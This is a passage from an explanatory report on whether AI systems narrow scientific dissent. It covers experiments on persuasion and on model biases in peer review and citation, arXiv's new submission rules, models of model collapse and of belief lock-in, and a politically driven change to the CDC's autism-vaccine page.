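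AI could contribute to this if its answers make agreement look wider than it is, which Li and colleagues call the "consensus illusion". The closest experimental evidence comes from the last of four studies by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues. They asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after talking to the AI, and to say how likely they would be to share it.

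After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When the AI argued for the theory, no model significantly increased the share who would post in its favour. Private beliefs moved about as much when the AI argued for the theory as when it argued against it, except with GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories. Even people whose belief did not fall after the AI argued against the theory became less willing to share it.

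This result is consistent with AI silencing people without persuading them, but there are other explanations. Participants may have reasonably decided that the evidence was too weak to repeat in public, or worried about looking foolish. The researchers didn't ask how many other people participants thought agreed with them, so the study can't show that feeling outnumbered kept them quiet. The posts were also hypothetical.

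A chatbot might even make dissent easier, because it lets people explore an unpopular idea in private and can tell them that others share their doubts. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would need to measure what people believe, how many others they think agree with them, and what they would say to colleagues, before and after they read an answer that gives only the consensus.

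## Could AI make it harder for scientists who disagree to be heard?

The persuasion experiments tested members of the public, but a dissenter who wants to correct a scientific error mainly has to persuade other researchers. To do that, dissenters need to publish papers, have them read and get funding for further work, and AI systems now have some influence over all three. There is good evidence that these systems favour established scientists and well-known papers. It is harder to establish whether dissenters have lost publications, readers or grants as a result.

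### Reviewers who consult AI

Journals and conferences ask a few specialists to review a paper before accepting it, and many of these reviewers now consult a chatbot, whether or not the rules allow it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. Some reviewers worked under a ban on language models and others under a rule that permitted limited help. In an anonymous survey, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model anyway, and 36.5 per cent of those under the looser rule admitted a use it did not allow. AI feedback also affects what reviewers write. At another conference, ICLR, 27 per cent of reviewers revised their assessments after receiving it, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026).

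AI could make it harder for dissenters to be heard if models prefer papers by established people, and several studies suggest they do. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) reports that models rated papers lower when authors came from lower-ranked institutions, and higher when they were senior or had a stronger publication history. In a few cases the models overcompensated and favoured the lower-ranked institutions. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites similar results for economics papers, where models preferred elite institutions, well-known economists and men. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that some models also rate papers higher when researchers attribute them to prominent authors and institutions.

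Human reviewers favour prestige too, so AI makes matters worse only if its bias is stronger or more uniform than theirs. A bias towards prestige can also help dissenters who are prestigious. It would have helped Peter Duesberg, who was wrong about HIV, but hurt Barry Marshall, who was right about ulcers.

It matters more whether AI reviewers mark down papers for being novel or for contradicting the consensus. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) comes close to testing the effect of novelty. It compared human reviews of 1,441 machine-learning papers with reviews by GPT-5-mini. The humans emphasised novelty and clarity more than the model did, and the model gave more weight to empirical rigour and implementation. The model also rated weaker papers higher than the humans did. Such a reviewer might favour a dissenter with a careful experiment over one with a bold idea and preliminary data.

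Neither that comparison nor the studies that changed only the authors' details isolate the effect of a contrarian conclusion. A 1977 experiment by the psychologist Michael Mahoney shows how to do so. He sent 75 reviewers manuscripts that described the same methods but reported different results. The reviewers were much harsher when the results contradicted the theory they presumably favoured. Researchers could repeat this with AI reviewers and compare the size of any bias with that of human reviewers.

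Even a modest bias could matter if reviewers at different journals relied on models that make similar mistakes. As with the firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, a second journal would then be more likely to repeat the first one's mistake, so a dissenter would gain less by resubmitting. So far, though, this is an inference from models' errors on other tasks.

Grant screening could do more damage than peer review, because an author can post a rejected paper online, but an experiment without funding doesn't happen. If funders used models to screen applications, the preference for prestige would probably carry over, though this too is an inference. Unlike peer reviewers, funders have legitimate reasons to consider an applicant's record, since they are paying for work that nobody has done yet, so it would be harder to separate bias from reasonable judgement.

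### Which papers AI tools recommend and cite

A dissenter's paper has little effect if nobody finds it. Researchers increasingly ask chatbots what to read, and a model that relies on citations or famous journals will tend to recommend work that is already well known.

In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested whether signs of prestige affect which papers AI models recommend. They wrote 250 computer science questions and gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten papers to choose from for each. They then swapped signs of prestige, such as the journal and citation count, between high-status and low-status papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged. The models changed their recommendation in 39 per cent of cases, and the changes tended to favour the paper that now looked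 more prestigious. Some of the changes may have been random, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

Telling the models to ignore prestige only partly corrected the bias. Mentions of prestige in their explanations fell much faster than its effect on their answers, so a user who read the explanations would underestimate the bias. A mild instruction to disregard fame and citations even made the three leading commercial models more sensitive to the swap.

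Models are also less critical of the papers they cite than people are. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language technology and asked six models to fill the gaps. In the original papers, 19 per cent of these sentences contrasted the cited work with the authors' own or disagreed with it, compared with 11 to 17 per cent in the models' versions. Models replaced critical sentences with supportive ones in 13 to 31 per cent of cases, but supportive sentences with critical ones in only 4 to 8 per cent. When they wrote a critical sentence, they cited work that was 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the work people chose. Giving GPT-5.1 access to web search hardly changed the tone of its citations.

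This probably exaggerates what happens when researchers write with AI. In the main test, the models received little more than the paper's title and the sentences on either side of the gap, which often didn't show that the authors disagreed with anyone. Researchers who want help with a criticism would tell the model so. The risk is greater when they let a model draft the literature review and don't check what it left out.

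Liu and colleagues also found that human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7 to 10 per cent of cases, while the models did so in less than 2 per cent. A dissenter outside a field's main circle of collaborators might therefore be more likely to be cited by a model than by a member of that circle.

Data on researchers' actual behaviour are more encouraging than the laboratory tests. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used records of 246 million visits to papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review. After Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, visitors from Bing began to open newer and less-cited papers than visitors from Google. Researchers who appeared to write with AI also went on to cite papers that were about four and a half months newer and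 had about 2 per cent fewer citations.

These effects are small, and authors who adopt AI may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Still, the results contradict the fear that AI was already steering scientists towards famous papers. The laboratory tests show what models select on their own, whereas real researchers can ignore a recommendation or search again. But the real-world data end in 2024, before AI systems could carry out long literature searches by themselves, and researchers may check the results of those searches less.

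Models may also apply the same preferences to people. Jinadu and colleagues cite research in which models asked to name leading physicists favoured senior and highly cited ones. If journalists or conference organisers rely on such lists, a junior dissenter may miss invitations without learning why, though the research doesn't show that anyone has lost an opportunity this way. An AI summary could also describe a scientist as "controversial" long after evidence has vindicated them.

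### Topics that suit AI

AI could also disadvantage dissenters by changing which topics are good for a career. If AI helps scientists publish more in some areas than in others, universities and funders that reward publications will favour those areas. Dissenters working elsewhere may then struggle to attract money and colleagues.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), is the largest study of this. They collected 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and used a language model to identify 310,957 that used AI from their titles and abstracts. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led research projects 1.4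 years sooner.

The researchers measured the range of topics using software that maps papers, placing those on similar subjects close together. Samples of AI papers covered an area about 4.6 per cent smaller than samples of other papers, and the difference appeared in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, so scientists seemed to gather around popular results without discussing each other's work.

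Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that science studies, but their evidence doesn't show that. They compare AI papers with other papers, and AI papers make up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so the range of science as a whole could have stayed the same or grown. Most of the AI in the study is older machine learning used to analyse data, not chatbots. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools.

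Their explanation is still worrying for dissenters. AI use was concentrated in topics with plenty of data, while a topic's funding priority made almost no difference. Hypotheses that hardly anyone works on have little data, so AI will mostly speed up work on theories that are already popular. Before Marshall and Warren's work, for example, an AI system could have analysed a great deal of data on stomach acid but very little on stomach bacteria. The funding result also doesn't show whether funders later favour topics where AI is used.

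*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), however, finds that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more highly cited, especially when researchers adapt AI to a field instead of applying a ready-made tool. Each paper can contain something new while the papers together cover fewer topics, so both findings can be true. Hao's team also found that AI papers had 1.3 fewer authors on average. Smaller teams could help a dissenter who has trouble recruiting collaborators, although they leave fewer places for junior scientists.

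### Monocultures that scientists don't notice

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett had warned of a similar narrowing on theoretical grounds. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes scientific monocultures, in which some methods, questions and viewpoints crowd out the alternatives. They distinguish two kinds in an interview for Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*. In a monoculture of knowing, scientists concentrate on the questions that AI is good at answering. In a monoculture of knowers, AI replaces people who would have approached a problem from different angles, so the field is less likely to notice a false assumption.

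They also argue that scientists may not see this happening, because AI can make them think they understand more than they do. People tend to mistake access to an explanation for understanding it. Scientists may also believe they are exploring every promising question when they are exploring only the ones that suit their tools. They may assume that an AI system has no point of view, or that it represents every point of view.

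These illusions would hinder dissenters in a way that a bias towards prestige would not. Colleagues who think they have covered all the plausible explanations will see no reason to consider another. If they also think AI is neutral, a critical AI review will seem more impartial to them than the same criticism from a rival, and the dissenter will find it harder to contest.

Hao's results fit the idea of a monoculture of knowing, and leading models make similar errors, which makes a monoculture of knowers plausible. The illusions have less support, because the examples in the interview come from people who use search engines and students who answer test questions with AI. Scientists may be better at recognising the limits of their understanding, at least within their own specialism, because failed experiments and critical colleagues remind them of those limits.

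### Cheap writing and new filters

The best evidence that AI helps outsiders concerns writing. Most leading journals publish in English, which puts scientists who learned it as a second language at a disadvantage. Kusumegi's team analysed 2.1 million papers from arXiv and two similar sites. After authors' abstracts began to show signs of AI writing, their output rose by 36 to 60 per cent, depending on the site, compared with similar authors whose abstracts showed none. The increase was 43 to 89 per cent for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24 to 46 per cent for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

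Names are a crude guide to someone's first language, and authors may start using AI just when they have several papers to finish. But we would expect this pattern if AI lowered the language barrier. A dissenter whom reviewers once ignored because of clumsy English now has a better chance of a fair reading.

The same tools help people produce large numbers of poor papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it. Good writing had been one way for an unknown author to show competence. The researchers warn that editors may now rely more on an author's reputation or university, which would cancel out some of what outsiders have gained. They didn't test this prediction.

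Gatekeepers have also added rules that limit submissions. ArXiv matters to dissenters because it posts papers without peer review, although volunteer moderators check them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit only two papers a calendar month and have no more than three active submissions. ArXiv calls this a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending in many poor papers, which could delay good ones by days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026).

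The limit mostly affects prolific authors, since someone who works alone rarely finishes 24 papers a year. A paper counts only against the person who submits it, so the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting, which a lone author can't do. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the limit, points out that rejected papers count as well, so an author who submits an unusual paper risks losing half of the month's allowance. Avasthi also mentions students who want to post several thesis chapters at once. Most of these people would have to wait a month or two. Unknown authors may benefit from faster moderation if the limit reduces the number of submissions, but there was no sign of a drop in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October.

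Two of arXiv's earlier rules seem more likely to affect dissenters. In January 2026, arXiv began requiring first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Until then, an email address from a reputable institution had been enough, according to Library Learning Space (2026). People without such an address already needed an endorser, so the change mainly affects students and academics entering a new field. An endorser doesn't have to agree with the newcomer, but someone who wants to challenge a field's main theory may find it harder to get one.

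The other rule, from late 2025, requires review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review before arXiv will post them. The Decoder notes that arXiv had never officially accepted them, but moderators had let them through at their discretion. Ordinary research papers are exempt, so a dissenter with new data can still post it. But critics who argue that a field has misread its existing evidence often do so in a review or position paper, and they now need approval from reviewers who may hold the view they are criticising.

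Researchers could use arXiv's records to help determine whether any of these rules has kept out good dissenting work. They could compare the submissions that arXiv declined or delayed before and after each rule change, grouped by the author's experience, institution and home field. They could then check how many of the declined papers later appeared in a journal.

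## Can AI-written text feed back into the consensus that AI repeats?

After arXiv posts papers written with AI, other scientists cite them and developers use them to train new models. If AI systems repeat the consensus and people publish the output, the consensus may appear to gain support without any new research.

This could happen through several loops, which need different evidence:

- **Retraining loop:** developers train new models on text that older models wrote.
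- **Preference loop:** a chatbot influences what its users believe, and developers train the next version to give the answers those users prefer.
- **Citation loop:** researchers and encyclopedia editors write with AI, and experts then rely on their papers and articles.

The citation loop doesn't depend on retraining. Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that the loop comes before retraining, because what people choose to publish and keep determines what later models can learn from.

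### How much text AI already writes

The most detailed figures come from biomedicine. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, examined almost 1.2 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025. They tracked 379 words that became much more common after chatbots appeared, such as "delves" and "potential", and projected how often authors would have used them without chatbots. In December 2025, for example, 50 per cent of abstracts contained "these", compared with a projected 33 per cent. AI could have added the word only to the 67 per cent of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it. Even if it did so at every opportunity, authors must have used AI for at least a quarter of abstracts (17/67).

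Combining many such words gave much higher estimates. By December 2025, 68 per cent of abstracts and 89 per cent of whole papers showed signs of AI help. For 2024, the new method puts the share of biomedical abstracts at 31 per cent, compared with the earlier minimum estimate of 13.5 per cent. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) reports a similar change in another field.

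A paper counts towards the 89 per cent even if the author used AI for a single paragraph, and much of the use is probably language editing. In 2025 the share was 72 per cent in countries where most people aren't native English speakers and 37 per cent in countries where most are. But AI help was about twice as common in Discussion passages, where authors interpret their results, as in Methods passages. The estimates also assume that people's own vocabulary hasn't changed much, but some authors may have picked up the telltale words from chatbots.

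AI text is spreading fastest on websites that few other sites link to. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI-detection software on 5.1 million archived pages and corrected for the software's errors. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share was rising by about 8 percentage points a year. The share was 33 per cent for pages only in English and 17 per cent for pages with no English. It was 12 per cent on the most central sites, which include Wikimedia and Harvard, and about 6 per cent on .gov and .edu sites.

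A developer who favours those central and official sites will therefore collect less AI text, but will also favour institutional positions over those of critics who publish on personal sites. Institutions also publish AI-assisted text. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an estimate that about 14 per cent of the text of United Nations press releases was AI-assisted by late 2024.

Wikipedia matters more than its size suggests because so many people and AI systems consult it. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that detection studies find a growing share of AI text in new articles. English Wikipedia permits AI writing only under narrow conditions, and its editors can fast-track the deletion of AI-written pages that nobody has reviewed. Software wrote Wikipedia articles before chatbots did, though. The first Wikipedia bot created articles from US census results, and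 according to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), software generated more than half the articles in the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian editions.

All these figures measure wording, while the critics' argument is about claims. Using a chatbot to edit language raises the count without adding any of the chatbot's opinions. A chatbot's claims can also appear in text that a person wrote. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes an article based on it without AI. Detection software would find nothing, although the list came from the model. So the share of AI-written text could be far higher or lower than the share of claims that began in a chatbot's answer.

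### Models that learn from other models

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme form of the retraining loop. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and used it to generate a new dataset of the same size. They then trained the next model on that dataset and repeated this several times. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

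Researchers call this deterioration model collapse. Rare content disappears first because a sample can miss it by chance. Suppose one document in a thousand defends a minority view, and a model writes a thousand new documents, each with the same chance of defending it. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them does. In that case, a model trained only on those documents has no examples of the view and can't pass it on.

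*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that in a simple model, the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original text. Forgetting was slow in these calculations. But if the same pattern holds for opinions, a consensus view that appears in ten thousand documents will survive about a hundred times as long as a dissenting view that appears in a hundred.

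Keeping human text in the training data prevents much of the damage. When Shumailov's team mixed in a random 10 per cent of the original data at each generation, performance fell only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse doesn't occur if developers add model-written text to the human text instead of replacing it. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, also found that fresh human text helped over ten rounds of self-training. But they found that scaling up the model made the collapse worse when a single model learned only from itself.

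Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think the danger has been badly overstated. They reviewed 28 papers and found eight different definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. Many of the most alarming results assume that developers delete all their data after each generation and train the next model only on its predecessor's output. Real developers keep their old data, add to it and try to improve its quality. But Schaeffer and colleagues take the loss of rare content seriously. A model can lose rare content and still perform very well on average, so good test scores wouldn't show whether dissenting views had been lost.

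An archive of human text also preserves only the disagreements of its time, which limits how much it can help correct expert errors. Everything written about ulcers by 1978 would include plenty of discussion of stomach acid but nothing by Marshall and Warren. New dissent can reach a model only through new text, and developers now have to find that text on a web where a quarter of the pages contain AI writing.

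### The lock-in model

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model the preference loop mathematically in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They argue that people and AI systems that learn from each other will eventually settle on false beliefs, and that contrary evidence will then have little effect. They call this state lock-in.

The model has *N* members, one AI system and *N* − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate an unknown number. In each round:

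1. Everyone takes a new measurement, which is right on average but contains a random error.
2. Each user combines all their own measurements with the AI's belief from the previous round.
3. The AI combines its own measurements with all the users' beliefs from the previous round.

Users never talk to each other. Each belief comes with a degree of confidence, which the recipient multiplies by a trust value. A trust of 1 leaves the confidence unchanged, and a trust of 0.2 reduces it to a fifth. The AI's trust in each user is λ1, and each user's trust in the AI is λ2.

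Private evidence grows steadily in this model. After ten rounds, a user has ten measurements and is ten times as confident as after one, if we measure confidence by precision (one divided by the variance). Shared confidence grows differently, because it goes round in a circle. The AI adds up the confidence of *N* − 1 users, each multiplied by λ1, and every user then receives the total multiplied by λ2. A full trip takes two rounds and multiplies the users' confidence by

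(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2

If this product is greater than 1, shared confidence grows exponentially and soon outweighs the private evidence. If it is smaller than 1, each trip adds less than the one before, and the private evidence eventually outweighs the shared confidence.

With 100 users, one AI, and both trust values at 0.2, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so confidence quadruples every two rounds, a growth factor of 2 per round. After ten rounds, the users' initial reports count as about a thousand measurements (2¹⁰ = 1,024) in each user's belief. Those reports came from only a hundred measurements, so each measurement has been counted about ten times. After twenty rounds, each has been counted about ten thousand times.

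The cause is double counting. Suppose you tell a friend that you think a café has closed. Your friend tells a neighbour, who mentions it to you a week later. You now feel surer, although nobody has checked. In the same way, the users in the model treat the AI's answer as independent evidence when part of it is their own earlier belief. They become more confident, and the AI then counts their more confident beliefs as independent evidence too. After ten rounds in the example, a user's own measurements supply less than 1 per cent of that user's confidence, so new evidence hardly changes what the user believes.

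Above the threshold, a user's combined belief, which includes what the user learned from the AI, has no chance of settling exactly on the truth. The proof in the paper's appendix is about this combined belief, but the printed theorem uses the symbol for the user's private estimate. That is a mistake, because the private estimate is just the average of the user's own measurements, so it approaches the truth whatever the AI does.

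The word "exactly" is important here. In the example with 100 users, the first few rounds dominate the combined belief, but those rounds contain hundreds of independent measurements, so the final belief would typically miss the truth by less than a tenth of the error in a single measurement. That is an excellent estimate, even if the users are far too sure of it.

The loop becomes dangerous when the early measurements share an error, a case the model excludes by assumption. If everyone studying ulcers had at first used Palmer's unsuitable method, averaging their results would not have helped, and better measurements in later rounds would have had almost no effect.

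### How realistic are the assumptions?

Users in the model don't know that the AI learned from them. If they knew how much of an answer came from their own earlier beliefs, they could subtract that part and the double counting would stop. No real user can do that precisely, but a rough correction may be enough. In the example, the threshold isn't reached if users reduce their trust in the AI from 0.2 to below 0.05.

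The result also depends on the AI adding up its users' confidence. With hundreds of millions of users, tiny trust values would then be enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues concede that people may trust large groups less; for example, a poll of five million may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI averaged its users' confidence instead, λ1 would be 1/(N − 1) and the number of users would cancel out. Lock-in would then require a λ2 above 1, meaning that users give the AI's belief more than full weight. It is an open question whether adding or averaging is closer to how developers use preference data, and the paper doesn't estimate either trust value for a real chatbot.

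The basic model treats trust as fixed. An extension in the appendix lets trust vary if it changes slowly and the product stays above 1. The extension doesn't cover users who abruptly stop trusting a chatbot after it gives them bad advice.

The model's least realistic feature is its lack of decisive outside checks. In the model, a trial like LEAP would count as just one more measurement and have little effect on the accumulated confidence. In reality, LEAP overturned the advice on peanuts within about two years because doctors could see that it was far better evidence than anything before it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion both work against lock-in.

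A simulation by Collins and colleagues in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) suggests that even simple checks can help a great deal. It models Rogers' paradox, the finding that although copying is easier than learning for oneself, it may bring a population no long-run gain because copiers spread outdated knowledge. The paradox remained when the simulation included an AI that tracked the population's average belief, but it disappeared when people who had copied the AI and failed could then learn for themselves. This works only if people notice the failure, and a parent who followed the advice on peanuts in 2005 could not have known whether it had caused their child's allergy.

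Most people who rate chatbot answers are not experts, which is another reason to doubt that the preference loop entrenches expert errors in particular. The loop would mainly strengthen popular beliefs. A developer who anchors answers to expert consensus gives users' opinions less influence, which lowers λ1 and weakens the loop. The loop could still entrench expert errors if experts form their views with the AI's help.

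*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer model and reaches a more qualified conclusion. In the model, each person receives one piece of evidence at the start, then repeatedly averages their beliefs with those of their contacts and an AI. The AI learns from the population's current beliefs. The paper compares the final consensus with the average of all the original evidence, which is the best estimate anyone could make.

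They find that if the AI updates slowly, developers can choose training weights that improve the consensus in a wide range of societies. If it updates too quickly, no choice of weights does so reliably, because the AI keeps absorbing beliefs that it has just shaped. A fast AI could still help, but its developers couldn't count on it without knowing a lot about who listens to whom. In a version with a majority and a minority group who mostly talk among themselves, training mainly on the majority's beliefs made the consensus worse, and the damage was greater when the groups were more separate.

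### Simulated users and real ones

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano played the users, and another copy played an authority that could see the users' opinions. The topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds:

- whether public debate in America has become stupider since Donald Trump's election in 2016;
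- whether population decline is good for future generations;
- whether *Citizens United*, a Supreme Court ruling on campaign spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics;
- whether people will remember Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

In each round, the authority stated a view and the simulated users updated theirs. On all four topics, opinions that had been spread out ended up close together near one end of the scale.

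The instructions given to the simulated users make this result less surprising. They described the authority as having expertise, limited each opinion to fewer than ten words and required an unambiguous stance, which ruled out answering that the question was complicated. The simulation also introduced no new evidence, and none of the topics has a clearly correct answer. So it shows that models with these instructions converge, but it can't show that they converge on something false or that evidence would fail to change their opinions.

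To study real people, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between ChatGPT models and 167,000 users over roughly a year. They extracted concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Diversity was high if two concepts picked at random from users' messages tended to be far apart on the tree. The main analysis covered only concepts about morality, politics or religion.

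If the loop reduces diversity, users' messages should become less varied over time. This happened with GPT-4, but with GPT-3.5 diversity rose, and both trends were statistically significant. On some other measures, diversity fell with GPT-3.5 too, so the result also depends on how one defines diversity.

The researchers then looked at the three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. On the main measure, the trend in diversity bent downwards at all three. The test relies on most other influences changing gradually, so that a sudden bend points to the update. But for the last GPT-3.5 update, the alternative measures gave conflicting results.

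Finally, they followed the most active 1 per cent of users and adjusted for language, date and other differences. All six versions of this analysis suggested that updates reduced diversity, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07). The six versions use much the same conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

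Even a clear fall in diversity wouldn't show that the loop exists. The analysis records what people wrote about, and they may have asked about fewer moral and political topics without changing their beliefs. For instance, a new version might have refused more of these requests, so users stopped making them. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred. To demonstrate the loop, someone would have to follow a particular belief from users into a new model and from there to other users. Wright and colleagues also found that answers became more diverse over successive generations of most model families, which is hard to reconcile with a strong loop.

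### When people stop looking for rare knowledge

People can also narrow what they know by choosing to ask an AI, which is easier than reading a book or visiting an archive. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, asks whether they would notice what they were missing and go back to those sources.

Peterson represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, 25 people each choose to learn something from the whole curve, learn something more cheaply from an AI, or do nothing. The AI offers only knowledge within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle. The 100 items people learned most recently make up public knowledge. People earn more if their item brings public knowledge closer to the truth, so rare knowledge is more rewarding to find when public knowledge contains little of it.

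The gap between public knowledge and the truth is measured on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Price of AI knowledge | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|
| Same as traditional learning | 0.09 |
| 20 per cent cheaper | 0.22 |
| 50 per cent cheaper | 0.40 |

Peterson's text describes the last two as 2.3 and 3.2 times as far from the truth as the first. The 2.3 fits the distances, but the 3.2 should be about 4.4.

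These results depend heavily on turnover between generations. In the main version, a new generation arrives every ten rounds and assumes that current public knowledge is all there is to know. Each generation therefore searches a narrower range than the last. Without this turnover, public knowledge loses some of its tails and then stabilizes. Peterson suggests that a "generation" could also be a chain of AI systems, in which someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article based on AI-edited encyclopedia entries. In that case, the narrowing might take months instead of decades.

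In Peterson's model, people who quickly learned how valuable rare knowledge had become could make up for a large price difference. The effect was also minimal when the AI covered two standard deviations either side of the mean instead of the default 0.75, a severe limit that cuts off more than two-fifths of the curve. The best AI model in Wright's study came fairly close to the diversity of Google's results. The two studies' measures aren't directly comparable, but this suggests that such AI models leave out less than Peterson assumed. However, Peterson's model may overstate the incentive to seek out rare knowledge, because real scientists can't see how far public knowledge is from the truth, and a dissenter may wait decades for the reward.

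*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* presents a different model, based on effort instead of price. In this model, people who work something out for their own purposes also add a little to what everyone knows. If AI gives them good advice on their particular problem, they make less effort, and shared knowledge suffers. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a model of this kind and accepts that the risk is real, but objects that the result depends on how much people cut back their effort, which nobody had measured. It also questions the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge of its own.

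### From papers back to experts

The citation loop affects expert consensus most directly, because experts read the papers. Suppose chatbots had existed in 2005. A paediatrician asks one about peanuts, is told that infants at risk should avoid them, and writes a review article that says so. Ten colleagues do the same. A few years later, a chatbot that searches the literature finds eleven more articles in favour of avoidance and reports that the evidence has grown. All eleven rest on the original advice, which no one has tested. This is the same double counting as in the lock-in model, with journal articles in place of users' beliefs.

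Some evidence suggests that AI's claims, as well as its wording, get into papers. Holzwarth and colleagues cite several studies that found a rise in references to sources that don't exist, a typical mistake of language models. An author who had looked for the source would have noticed, so at least some researchers publish a model's output without checking it. Liu and colleagues found that models tend to turn critical citations into supportive ones. This could make a disputed claim look more widely accepted each time someone drafts a literature review with a model and doesn't check the citations.

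Retrieval can speed up the loop, since a system that searches the web can find a new article as soon as a search engine lists it. *RAG Collapse* reports simulations in which models' answers collapsed when the documents they retrieved were their own writing. It also notes that writers have long copied from the same few search results. AI makes this copying easier, so there can be many more copies.

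Good reviewing practice can break the loop. Systematic reviewers look for the original trials and judge each by its methods, so fifty articles that repeat one piece of advice add nothing to the evidence. The American panel of 2010 rejected the evidence for delaying allergenic foods as too weak, even though the advice had been repeated for years. Medicine has many such reviews. In subjects where the literature is mainly interpretation, such as history or foreign policy, there is often no trial to go back to, and it is much harder to tell repetition from independent support.

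## Who decides which institutions an AI treats as authoritative?

Systematic reviewers go back to the original trials, but a chatbot's developer may prefer a simpler rule, such as following the national health agency on questions about vaccines. Whoever controls the agency can then change what the chatbot tells people without changing the model or asking the developer. The developer has power too, since someone at the company must choose which institutions the model follows.

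A rule that AI systems should defer to a government agency makes that agency more worth controlling. A minister who rewrote a health page used to reach mainly the people who read it, and doctors who disagreed could warn their patients. If several popular chatbots follow the page, the same edit reaches far more people, and the chatbots' answers may not mention the change.

### The page on autism and vaccines

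The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the main public health agency of the United States. Until 19 November 2025, its page on autism said that studies had shown "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". That version, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* (2024), also said that researchers had found no link with any vaccine ingredient.

The new version, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*, says the statement that vaccines do not cause autism is "not an evidence-based claim" because no study has ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause it. It also says health authorities have ignored studies that support a link.

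The CDC is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, whose head, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had repeatedly linked vaccines to autism. Debra Houry, who resigned as the CDC's chief medical officer that August, said the agency's scientists took no part in the decision, according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. Axios' *CDC changes website to promote debunked vaccines-autism link* cites a Washington Post report that the change surprised career scientists. A department spokesman told Axios that the page now reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science", but didn't answer questions about who was involved.

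The department also cites a legal reason on the page for withdrawing the old statement: the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish. Officials used this requirement to replace an accurate statement with a misleading one.

One accurate sentence, the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk, also for political reasons. According to the note, the department had kept it because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy, whose vote Kennedy had needed to become health secretary.

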